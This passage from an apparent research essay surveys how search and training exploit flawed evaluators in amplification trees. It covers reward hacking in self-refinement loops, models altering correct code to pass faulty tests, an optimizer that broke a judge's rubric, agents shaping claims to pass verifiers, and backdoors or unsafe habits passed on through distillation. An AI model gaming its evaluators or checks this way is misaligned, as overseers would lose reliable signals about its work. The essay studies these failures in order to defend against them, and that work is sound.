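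Christiano did not dispute that the overseer's search might be safer, but said he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification. Wei Dai had already taken that into account, and was worried about flaws that meta-execution itself would introduce. Breaking a task into subtasks is like programming, and people can make mistakes doing it. The flimsy bridge is an example of such a mistake, since whoever designed the tree gave the strength node only a summary.

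In a related discussion, Wei Dai asked why an agent's proposals should be more dangerous than the overseer's own decisions, which can also have unforeseen effects. Christiano answered that an overseer who makes a sophisticated decision understands why it works. He made an exception for an overseer who runs a very powerful search, because "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason." People can trust a reasoned decision partly because somebody followed the reasoning, but a search returns a highly graded answer without reasons, whether the training algorithm or the root ran it.

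Wei Dai's example was a person defending a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. The person tries many defenses, and one of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack. Because this defense appears to work, the person uses it more and more. Through trial and error, without any machine learning, the person has adopted a policy that exploits the detector's blind spot.

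Wei Dai is probably right that an overseer with some discretion will do less damage than a training process with none. But Christiano's requirement still applies, because a competitive system will search hard on some questions, and its evaluators will need to withstand that search.

### Exploits that nobody plans

Christiano's main hope in the essay was an overseer that is smarter than the agent it evaluates and can see something of how the agent thinks. An overseer is normally at a disadvantage because it has to guard every weak point, while the agent needs to exploit only one. If the overseer can see which weak point the agent is choosing, it can concentrate on guarding that one.

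Wei Dai pointed out that watching an agent's thoughts for attacks on the overseer fails when the pressure comes from training. Suppose the agent's line of thought about an unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation and earns a very high reward. Training then reinforces that line of thought. The agent never considers how to attack the overseer, so an overseer watching its thoughts would find nothing suspicious.

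Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and proposed having the amplified system inspect successive versions of the model during training. If it found an attack developing, developers could return to an earlier version and retrain from there. The proposal depends on training being slow and continuous, so that there is always an earlier model whose amplified version can oversee the current one. Wei Dai replied that a dumb process with enough computation would eventually find every attack, and that future training methods might recognize where a gradual change was heading and jump straight to the end result. Hubinger also conceded that how to look for attacks was still "a very open question".

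Hubinger was more skeptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. In his preferred scheme, the model learns its answers by imitation, and a separate training signal rewards it for being transparent to its overseer. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about this version, because reinforcement learning would then put pressure only on the judgement of transparency.

An internal search can likewise exploit a flaw without any node intending to, but it has no series of gradually changing models to inspect, because the root receives the winner of 1,024 designs in one step. An inspector could instead examine the list of candidates and their grades, if the tree keeps that list. In the bridge example, about two of the 1,024 designs will be flimsy, and an inspector might notice that the top two both cite wind-tunnel tests of other decks. This would be easier than finding the same preference in a trained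 model's weights.

Training can also produce unintended internal search. Wei Dai considered an agent whose overseer takes ten times as much compute to run as the agent itself. The agent might learn a rough model of the overseer and search for actions that the model predicts the overseer would approve. This search could exploit the model's errors as well as the overseer's.

### FAR.AI's risk ratings

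*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives subjective ratings of how likely a main system is to exploit its helper models.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
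| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitative amplification rates low on incentive because a model that consults copies of itself has reason to avoid questions likely to make them fail. It rates high on ability because the model may know its own weaknesses, which the copies share. The essay adds that if any part of the question tree becomes adversarial, its answer could "infect" the rest.

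FAR.AI's low incentive rating for amplification seems right for a tree that does not search. It seems too low for a tree whose root selects the best of 1,024 answers, because that selection favors the judge's errors even if every node is disposed to avoid them. Such a tree would have the high ability FAR.AI assigns to amplification, but its incentive would be closer to the high rating FAR.AI gives scalable oversight.

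FAR.AI's forecasts from March 2023 also bear on Christiano's view that designers must fix the vulnerabilities. They gave a 20 percent chance that somebody would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that somebody would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that nobody ever would. The bar for a solution was fairly low, since attackers could still cause limited losses but not catastrophes. These forecasts were guesses, but if they are even roughly right, a plan that needs secure evaluators first is risky.

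### One model as author and judge

Some experiments have optimized against an evaluator without training any model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both judge and author. The judge graded a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay in response. The loop ran for five revisions on each of 23 essays, under four settings that varied how much of the earlier exchange each role could see. Human raters with a background in the humanities graded the essays by the same rubric, without seeing the exchange.

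With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did, and the human scores fell at the last revision. Their scores matched closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or got worse towards the end.

The researchers also gave each essay to another copy of the judge that had not seen the exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop and not simply from using a language model as a judge. It was worse when both roles saw three earlier revisions instead of one. When they saw different numbers of revisions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant.

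This is mildly encouraging for amplification, because a judge in a tree is more like the copy that read each essay fresh. But Pan and colleagues tested only five revisions, and the author model rewrote a single essay instead of choosing the best of many. A larger search could find essays that fool even a fresh judge. GPT-4 also showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and its human scores rose in the later revisions, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of how badly a current model would do.

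More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. In *COBALT* (2026), models wrote code over several turns while receiving feedback from tests, some of which were wrong. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests, and adding faulty tests to their training data only partly fixed this.

*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. On creative writing and coding tasks whose instructions contained a loophole, models exploited it 50 to 70 percent of the time. The researchers then had each model criticize its own answer and use that criticism to rewrite the instructions, which typically reduced exploitation by more than 90 percent. In a tree, the root could similarly examine a suspicious winner and revise the question it gives to the judge. But the method relies on the flaw being in written instructions, where a model can read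 and correct it, and the strength node's bias toward wind-tunnel tests isn't in any instructions.

The contract-analysis work that Wahi describes shows how such a loop can keep its mistakes without changing any weights. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another, the agent, and the system kept versions that scored well. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer's revisions led the agent to fill its explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. This raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding defects in contracts. Because the change was in the prompt, it affected every later contract too.

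Another optimizer, meant to improve a judge of code quality, replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the working judge's had been, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the system promoted the broken prompt.

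To fix this, Wahi let simple mechanical checks overrule the language model that approves changes. Over about 50 iterations, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the individual failures are clear enough. Designers of amplified systems should therefore watch any text that nodes reuse, such as standing instructions or shared notes, as well as the model's weights.

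### What distillation keeps

Distillation can turn an error found by internal search into a model's usual answer. If a new model faithfully learns the answers that the bridge tree gives after searching 1,024 designs, it will propose a flimsy bridge on its first try about 87 percent of the time, compared with once in 500 tries for the old proposer. Asking for fewer candidates then no longer prevents the error. Wei Dai's argument relies on the overseer's control over the search, and that control has to prevent the error before distillation.

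Students can inherit a teacher's bad habits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with teacher agents that tended to delete things. When teacher and student both had 8 billion parameters, the student chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.2 percent for a student without such a teacher. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across training runs. With 32 billion parameters, the rates were 22.8 percent with such a teacher and 6.6 percent without.

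Some behaviors transfer much less reliably. The teacher models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse a request whenever a trigger appeared. Student models trained on text sampled from these teachers picked up little of it, while those trained to match the teachers' probabilities for each word could pick up much more. Broader behavior, such as knowledge related to a benchmark, transferred even through sequences of numbers the teachers had written.

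An error that appears in most of a tree's bridge designs will probably survive distillation, because it is more like a broad habit than a backdoor. One that appears only on a rare kind of question may not survive if the new model learns from sampled answers, as it did in the 2018 amplification experiments. Losing the error this way would be luck, and *Selective Transfer* warns developers not to treat distillation as a reliable barrier.

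Distillation can itself add Goodhart pressure. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher scores them, much as in approval-based amplification. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a case in which the teacher gave high scores to rare, defective answers, and training made them common until the student's performance collapsed. Excluding those answers from training let the student recover. In another pairing of models, the teacher's scores rose with correctness and this problem did not arise.

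*Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how a student can exploit a teacher without giving better answers. If the student repeats itself, the teacher starts to predict more repetition, so the two appear to agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured difference between them by a factor of 63. A student trained to minimize this difference can therefore learn to repeat itself. The distillation step creates this weakness, so securing the search inside the tree, even perfectly, would not remove it.

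Distillation also gives developers a chance to filter out reward hacking. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests detecting examples in which a model hacks its reward and removing them before training a new model on the rest. Removing them may be impossible during the original reinforcement learning, because a large share of the attempts may involve hacking and the model still learns something useful from them.

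For the bridge tree, developers could ask engineers to read the full proposals behind a few winning designs. Since 87 percent of the winners are flimsy, a sample of five would almost certainly include a flimsy one. A check this small would usually miss an error that affects only one winner in 10,000. On questions too hard for any engineer, the developers would have to rely on another amplified evaluator.

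## Experiments on search against an imperfect evaluator

In the experiments closest to an internal search, one model writes many candidate answers and a fixed evaluator picks one, with no tree search. Researchers then compare the evaluator's score with a better measure of quality. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because researchers can look up the right answers.

### How best-of-n rises and falls

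In an early experiment on school mathematics, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions had reached the right answer. On new problems, the first model wrote many attempts and the verifier chose among them. Choosing among 100 attempts helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until the verifier had 400 attempts to choose from (8.6 bits of selection pressure), then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger model, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking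 each solution thoroughly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tried to predict where such a turn occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences, then generated n answers and kept the one a proxy scored highest.

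They measured the pressure of this search by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gold score relative to an average unselected answer, their results fit the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode that gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence of the peak.

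That difference is much larger when measured by the number of candidates. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, put the peak at d = 2 and give the following scores.

| Candidates | Selection pressure, at most | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 7.2 bits | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 10.0 | 0.66 |
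| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 24.5 bits | 16.0 | 0 |

On this curve, a designer who searches seven times the optimal number of candidates loses only 5 percent of the possible gain. But R is an average over many questions, so a small drop could come from a few disastrous answers among many good ones.

Gao and his coauthors chose the curve's form using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more search. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Somewhat surprisingly, answers from a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same divergence as answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the more capable proposer did not exploit the proxy any faster. That is mildly reassuring for amplification, although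 the comparison covers only two model sizes.

More training data also helps an evaluator withstand search, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the search may use. The formula fits the data very closely, for best-of-n and for another method of optimization. It implies that extra search stops helping once K reaches some multiple of log M. To double the amount of useful divergence, developers therefore have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

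Search can also exploit image evaluators. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used a model that rates beauty to guide a search over 390 images per prompt. The average beauty score rose from 6.06 to 7.75, but a separate measure of how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.67. They call this verifier hacking. When a model of human preferences guided the search instead, its own score rose from 0.94 to 1.68, and the scores for beauty and prompt matching improved slightly. By these measures, whether the same amount of search did harm depended on the evaluator.

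### Why a good average is not enough

Developers usually test an evaluator on ordinary answers and report its average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show mathematically why this tells them little about a large search. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on the answers a proposer ordinarily gives, with scores between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, the quality of the chosen answer falls short of the best achievable by at most

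C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

C is larger when good answers are rarer. If one answer in 100 is good and the rest are worthless, C is about 100. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger search is more likely to include a good answer, but the second term grows because it is also more likely to include an answer that the evaluator badly overrates.

The bridge tree shows where the second term comes from. Suppose the judge grades 499 designs in 500 perfectly and overrates the remaining one by a point. Its mean squared error is only 0.002, which would look excellent in a test. But at N = 500 the second term reaches 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. A search of that size has a 63 percent chance of including the overrated design. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems best-of-N cannot avoid a loss of about this size.

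The best N balances the two terms and grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). If developers make the judge's typical error ten times smaller, they can search only about 4.6 times as many candidates before further search does more harm than good. The guaranteed shortfall also shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, whereas the best possible method would shrink it by a factor of ten.

Huang and colleagues offer such a method, which they call InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by

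max(0, (score − λ)/b),

where b controls how cautious the method is and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and for small b no answer becomes more than roughly 1/b times as likely as before. A quantilizer has a similar limit of 1/q. With best-of-N, a larger sample always means stronger selection, but here b sets the strength and a larger sample only makes the result more accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under the new method rose and stayed up.

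Khalaf and colleagues proved that quality changes direction at most once as the search grows, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this result to find the threshold. It takes a sample of answers with both the evaluator's scores and the true scores, and calculates how many candidates to search. In their experiments, it stopped the search near peak quality with little extra computation.

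These methods need information that an amplification tree may lack. HedgeTune requires true scores for some answers, and a good choice of b depends on the judge's error and on how rare good answers are. Developers could measure these quantities on bridges that engineers can assess and hope the measurements carry over to harder questions. Huang and colleagues warn that the right N may be impossible to know for any particular question.

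An exact final check largely removes the danger. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies searches in which a quick score only decides which candidates go first to a resource-intensive check, such as running a program on hidden tests. The search stops when a candidate passes, so a flawed score wastes checks but never causes the system to accept a failing answer. If candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to pass, the paper's algorithm uses at most a constant multiple of the resources needed by the best possible search. On competition mathematics and programming, it used 2.9 and 5.5 times fewer resources on average than the most efficient fixed plan that solved every problem. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that some assumption linking scores to correctness is necessary, because otherwise any method can end up using far more resources than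 the best possible search. An amplified system could use this approach for a theorem or a program, but not for a bridge design, which has no comparable check.

### Search guided by scores for unfinished work

Best-of-n compares only finished answers, while a tree search also scores unfinished ones, so it can drop a bad line of reasoning early and put more effort into a promising one. In mathematics the evaluator is usually a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step. A node in an amplification tree would do something similar if it had to choose which of several half-finished bridge designs to explore with more subquestions.

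Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no advantage in scoring earlier. They compared several kinds of tree search with best-of-eight on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter model and the process reward model its developers had trained for it.

| Method | What it keeps | Accuracy | Text generated, relative to best-of-eight |
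|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-eight | The finished solution whose final step scores highest | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search | The four partial solutions with the highest scores | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Steps that led to high-scoring finished solutions | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy search | The highest-scoring of 20 possible next steps | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Best-first search | Whichever partial solution anywhere scores highest | 46.0% | 8.0 |

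The differences between the first three methods are not statistically significant, so the result is best read as no gain despite much more computation. Best-first search did badly partly because it reached a final answer only about half the time.

The evaluator was the weak point. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8 percent of problems, so the model often wrote a right answer that the evaluator failed to choose. A plain majority vote, with no evaluator, scored 71.4 percent. Cinquin and colleagues also designed an algorithm that keeps sampling possible next steps until a higher score no longer justifies more sampling. It scored between 70.5 and 71.4 percent, so searching harder for high step scores did not produce better answers. Tree search relies on the scores of early steps, and the correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but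 only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically how such scores derail a search. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Any other partial solution is a dead end. In their model, the evaluator's score for a partial solution is

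score = true value + bias + noise.

The bias is a bounded systematic error, and the noise is normally distributed and independent for each candidate. Neither the bound on the bias nor the spread of the noise grows as a solution gets longer, which matches the finding that later scores are more reliable.

A greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step, so it fails and cannot recover once a single dead end outscores every viable candidate. One large evaluator error in favor of a dead end is enough to cause this. With many dead ends, there are more chances for such an error, and the search picks the dead end that benefited most. A beam search that keeps the top w candidates is safer because it loses every viable candidate only when at least w dead ends outscore all of them.

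Suppose a step produces 16 candidates, there is no bias, and a viable candidate's true value exceeds a dead end's by one standard deviation of the noise. The error model then gives the following chances of losing every viable candidate in that step.

| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Greedy search | Beam search keeping four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 14 | 56% | 16% |
| 1 | 15 | 74% | 39% |

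A wider beam and a better proposer both help a lot. A weak proposer supplies fewer viable candidates and more dead ends that might outscore them by luck. Joo and Klabjan conclude that generating more candidates may not solve this problem, because it adds to both groups.

Evaluator error does more damage in deeper searches, because the search has to keep a viable candidate at every step and the probabilities of doing so multiply. A greedy search with a 12 percent risk of leaving the viable path at each of ten steps has a 28 percent chance of still being on it at the end. Best-of-n relies on the evaluator for one choice, which may explain why it did about as well as tree search. An amplification tree whose nodes each pass up only the highest-graded plan would face the same compounding risk, unless a later node can detect the mistake and backtrack.

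Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, concerns a kind of error that the table leaves out, where an evaluator overrates a whole group of similar candidates. It keeps the set of candidates with the highest value of

total score − B√(sum of similarities),

where the sum covers every pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself, and B reflects how large the evaluator's errors may be. Two identical candidates incur a penalty of 2B, and two unrelated ones a penalty of about 1.41B. With B at 0.5, a pair of near-copies that both score 0.9 is worth 0.8, while an unrelated pair scoring 0.9 and 0.7 is worth 0.89. The search therefore keeps the unrelated pair. Joo and Klabjan prove that if similar candidates receive similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the evaluator could be making about the set.

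They tested this with two small language models, four sets of mathematics problems, and searches of 16 or 64 candidates, for a total of 16 settings. They report average gains of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary step-guided beam search and the best accuracy in 14 of the 16 settings. The method adds well under 1 percent to the running time and needs no retraining.

Maximin search is probably better than ordinary step-guided search, but only modestly, and those figures make the improvement sound larger than it is. Four of the 14 best results are ties with another method. The accuracies listed for the separate settings give average gains of about 3 to 28 percent. The largest gains come from competition sets of only 30 problems, where one model's accuracy rose from 8.9 to 16.7 percent. Across all 16 settings, the average gain is about 2 percentage points.

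Ordinary step-guided search was more accurate with 64 candidates than with 16 for both models on all four problem sets, so the results also do not show accuracy falling as the search grows. Any decline like the one in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment must begin beyond 64 candidates. Ordinary step-guided search did worse than best-of-n in nine of the 16 settings, which fits the argument that errors in step scores waste part of a search.

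The clearest support for maximin search comes from a test in which Joo and Klabjan added noise to the scores on 100 problems. At one fairly high noise level, ordinary step-guided search lost 12.7 percent of its original accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4 percent. At three times that level, the losses were 16.9 and 5.4 percent. Judges in an amplification tree will surely make errors, so a method that tolerates errors is useful even if it adds little when the judge is good. But independent noise is easier to tolerate than a consistent bias, such as a preference for irrelevant wind-tunnel tests.

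### A search that missed an available exploit

The experiments above used random sampling or scores for separate steps. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) instead had an AI agent revise its work in response to a verifier's scores, and looked for a particular exploit they knew was possible.

The agent designed machine-learning pipelines. For each one, it chose the data features, the model type and the model's settings, and gave reasons for these choices. The verifier tested each reason by reversing the choice (for example, removing a feature the agent said mattered), retraining and measuring how much accuracy fell. The Rationale Consistency Score is the average of these drops, with any increase in accuracy counting as zero.

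An agent could raise this average by giving fewer reasons. Suppose it gives eight, four with an average drop of 0.04 and four with no drop, for a score of 0.02. Leaving out the four useless reasons doubles the score to 0.04, although the pipeline is the same. Removing padding is harmless in itself, but an agent that pursued the score far enough would give one safe reason and explain almost nothing.

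The search maximized accuracy plus λ times the consistency score. Before asking whether it exploited the verifier, Lee, Kim and Park measured whether the verifier had any influence on it. Their pressure ratio is

ρ = average of (λ × consistency score) / standard deviation of accuracy.

If the verifier's weighted score averages 0.002 and accuracy varies between pipelines with a standard deviation of 0.05, then ρ, the ratio of the two, is 0.04. Differences in accuracy will then decide almost every comparison, and the agent has little to gain from exploiting the verifier. In the agent's usual configuration, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six data sets, partly because another rule often reduced the verifier's weight. If an agent doesn't exploit a verifier when ρ is this low, that is no evidence that the verifier is secure.

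The same caution applies to the bridge tree. If the grades depend almost entirely on cost, the search will rarely exploit the strength node, and a tester might conclude that the node is reliable. The weakness would appear only when somebody gave strength more weight.

Lee and colleagues then raised λ in stages from 0 to 20, which brought ρ as high as 41.7 on one data set and 63.7 on another. At the highest weight, the verifier now changed which pipeline the system selected in 72 percent of runs, sometimes lowering validation accuracy by up to 0.19. Yet the number of reasons the agent gave showed no significant downward trend on any data set, and neither a different search rule nor twice as many rounds of proposals changed this.

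When a prompt explained the scoring rule and told the agent to state fewer claims while preserving accuracy, the number of claims fell by 18 to 35 percent on four of the six data sets and hardly changed on the other two. So the agent was capable of the exploit on at least those four data sets, but the search failed to find it.

This is evidence against the idea that strong pressure on a flawed evaluator must produce every available exploit, but it is weaker than the size of ρ suggests. Lee and colleagues call the null result "largely structural". The feedback gave the agent its scores but never the number of claims, so it had little chance to learn that shorter lists could score higher. Each run also made at most 38 proposals, about a tenth of the number at which Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall. The deployed version of the score sometimes tests several claims about features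 together, so leaving one out might not have raised the score. With 15 runs per data set, the statistical tests could detect only a large trend.

The pressure ratio ρ is limited too, because it is high whenever accuracy barely varies, even if the verifier changes no decision, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. By the same formula, a verifier that gave every pipeline the same generous score would have a high ρ but no influence. They therefore also report how often the verifier changes the selected pipeline, which is probably the more useful measure for a tree.

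In the usual configuration, on a data set of product descriptions, including the verifier's score in the search was associated with lower accuracy (0.675 instead of 0.794) and a lower consistency score (0.056 instead of 0.163) on new data. Lee and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that such a verifier can backfire. But ρ on that data set was 0.007, the lowest of the six, and it is hard to see how so little pressure could do so much damage. Chance differences between runs seem at least as likely an explanation.

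### Asking the verifier first

Lee and colleagues found more signs that the agent was selecting claims to pass its verifier's check when it could consult the verifier before committing to an answer. The agent could test the effect of removing a feature up to four times for each proposal, and it used nearly all of these tests. The researchers had decided in advance that fewer claims, with a larger share of them passing, would suggest this kind of selection. Both changes appeared on four of the six data sets, although most were no larger than the differences between two identical runs.

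They then computed the consistency score on data that neither the agent nor the search had used. It fell by half or more on three data sets.

| Data set | Without advance tests | With advance tests | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 0.034 | 0.016 | A scoring rule limits the credit that small pipelines can get |
| Synthetic data | 0.188 | 0.095 | The same rule affected two of three runs, and results varied widely |
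| Product descriptions | 0.069 | 0.024 | Results varied widely between runs |

On credit scoring, the share of claims that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent while the score on new data fell by half. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have thought the explanations were improving. The scoring rule may account for part of the fall in score, because it applied only to small pipelines, which included every winning pipeline in the group with advance tests and none in the other group. These results are suggestive, but the experiment would need repeating with a rule that treats all pipelines alike.

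If these results hold up, they matter for how designers connect the nodes of a tree. A proposer that submits its bridge designs once, without seeing any grades, cannot adjust them to the judge, but one that can query the strength node first might drop whatever that node flags and keep whatever it fails to examine. Designers could limit such queries or have a separate judge make the final choice. Either option would have a drawback, because advance criticism also helps honest proposers fix real flaws.

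### What a test of amplification would need

None of the main experiments uses people as the evaluator. Gao's study treats another model's score as the truth, so it cannot capture the mistakes people make, and the mathematics experiments compare results with an answer key. People may well be harder to fool than a small reward model. But *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that contractors working under time pressure correctly labeled deliberately flawed solutions less often as the model writing them trained for more rounds against a small verifier. The nodes of an amplification tree would also work under tight limits.

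The evaluators also work alone. Each scores a whole or partial solution in a single pass, whereas a judge in an amplification tree can consult other nodes. Scoring a long chain of reasoning steps doesn't divide the judging either, because a single evaluator scores every step. Experiments on evaluators that work alone can therefore neither support nor refute Christiano's case for security amplification.

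The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks. A bridge design has no answer key, and even in school mathematics, a solution can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was trained on some solutions of that kind.

A more direct test would compare a judge working alone with judges that can consult one, two or three levels of other nodes, while the number of candidates grows from a few to many thousands. Experts who had not seen the grades would assess the winners. If security amplification works as Christiano hopes, each added level should lower β and move the peak of the curve to a larger search. If the peak does not move, the extra levels add work without making the judge harder to fool.

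## Whether the evaluators in a tree share blind spots

Consulting other nodes makes a judge harder to fool only if those nodes fail on different inputs. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 10 percent of designs, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or three of them err on the same design is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three evaluators are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Three identical evaluators always vote alike, so their majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Lyons used the same calculation for computers that run three copies of a module and take a majority vote, and explicitly assumed that the modules fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out at random, but doubtful for three copies of one language model.

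### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposes reliability amplification to deal with random failures. He imagines that on one day in a million he would turn against his group for no particular reason. A tree with many copies of him would be far more likely to contain such a copy. If each of ten nodes fails 1 percent of the time and any failure spoils the answer, the tree fails almost 10 percent of the time. Further rounds would compound the problem, so each round needs a step that makes failures rarer again.

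In his proposal, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each then approves as many of the three suggestions as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent goes bad with a small probability ε, the chance that at least two do is about 3ε², or 0.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. The chance that just one does is much higher, about 3ε. If the other two cannot recognize its suggestion as bad, the group picks it a third of the time, and the failure rate is still ε, the same as for a single agent. Any ability to recognize bad suggestions lowers that rate.

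This is harder than voting on a sum, because good answers can differ. Two honest engineers may propose incompatible bridge designs and fail to unite against a bad third design. The scheme also fails if the bad agent is much smarter than the others. The discussion also takes time the agents could have spent on the problem.

One reader objected that the scheme increases the error rate on any question an agent usually gets wrong. If three nodes each have a 60 percent chance of error on some question, their majority is wrong 65 percent of the time. Christiano leaves such cases to security amplification. He points out that showing ten copies of himself the same corrupting argument would produce ten corrupted copies. Similarly, irrelevant wind-tunnel tests raise the strength node's ratings, so nine copies reading the same summary would all overrate the flimsy deck.

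### How search finds the overlap

A small overlap between blind spots matters much more in a search than in an ordinary test. Suppose the bridge tree has three judges, each of which badly overrates one design in 500, and any design that two of them badly overrate wins. The table compares three panels. In the middle panel, a tenth of each judge's blind spot is common to all three, and the rest is independent.

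| Panel | Designs that fool the majority | Chance that 1,024 candidates include one | Chance that 10,240 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 1 in 500 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| A tenth of each blind spot shared | 1 in 4,800 | 19% | 88% |
| Independent blind spots | 1 in 83,000 | 1.2% | 12% |

The middle panel withstands only about ten times as much search as one judge, a gain of just over 3 bits, and nearly all the designs that fool it come from the shared tenth. It would still look excellent in a test, because a sample of 1,000 ordinary designs would reveal no failure about 80 percent of the time.

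Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar argument about safety research written by AI. Optimizing for reviewers' approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and shared weights and training data may make those mistakes more correlated. They add that debate and recursive reward modelling, two relatives of amplification, have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

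Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics for judges that give scores. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's average error is

v = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

Suppose a panel averages the scores of J judges, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If the errors are independent, the variance v of the panel's average error shrinks towards zero as J grows. If ρ is 0.25, v never falls below a quarter of σ², however many judges the designers add. In general, the panel has the same v as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges.

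Afrin and Shihab prove that when a search keeps the best of K candidates, the panel overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, leaving aside any error that is the same for every candidate. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, a condition that a rare but enormous error, like the one that favors the flimsy deck, can violate. By this formula, a panel equivalent to four independent judges has the same limit under 20 bits of selection as one judge has under 5 bits.

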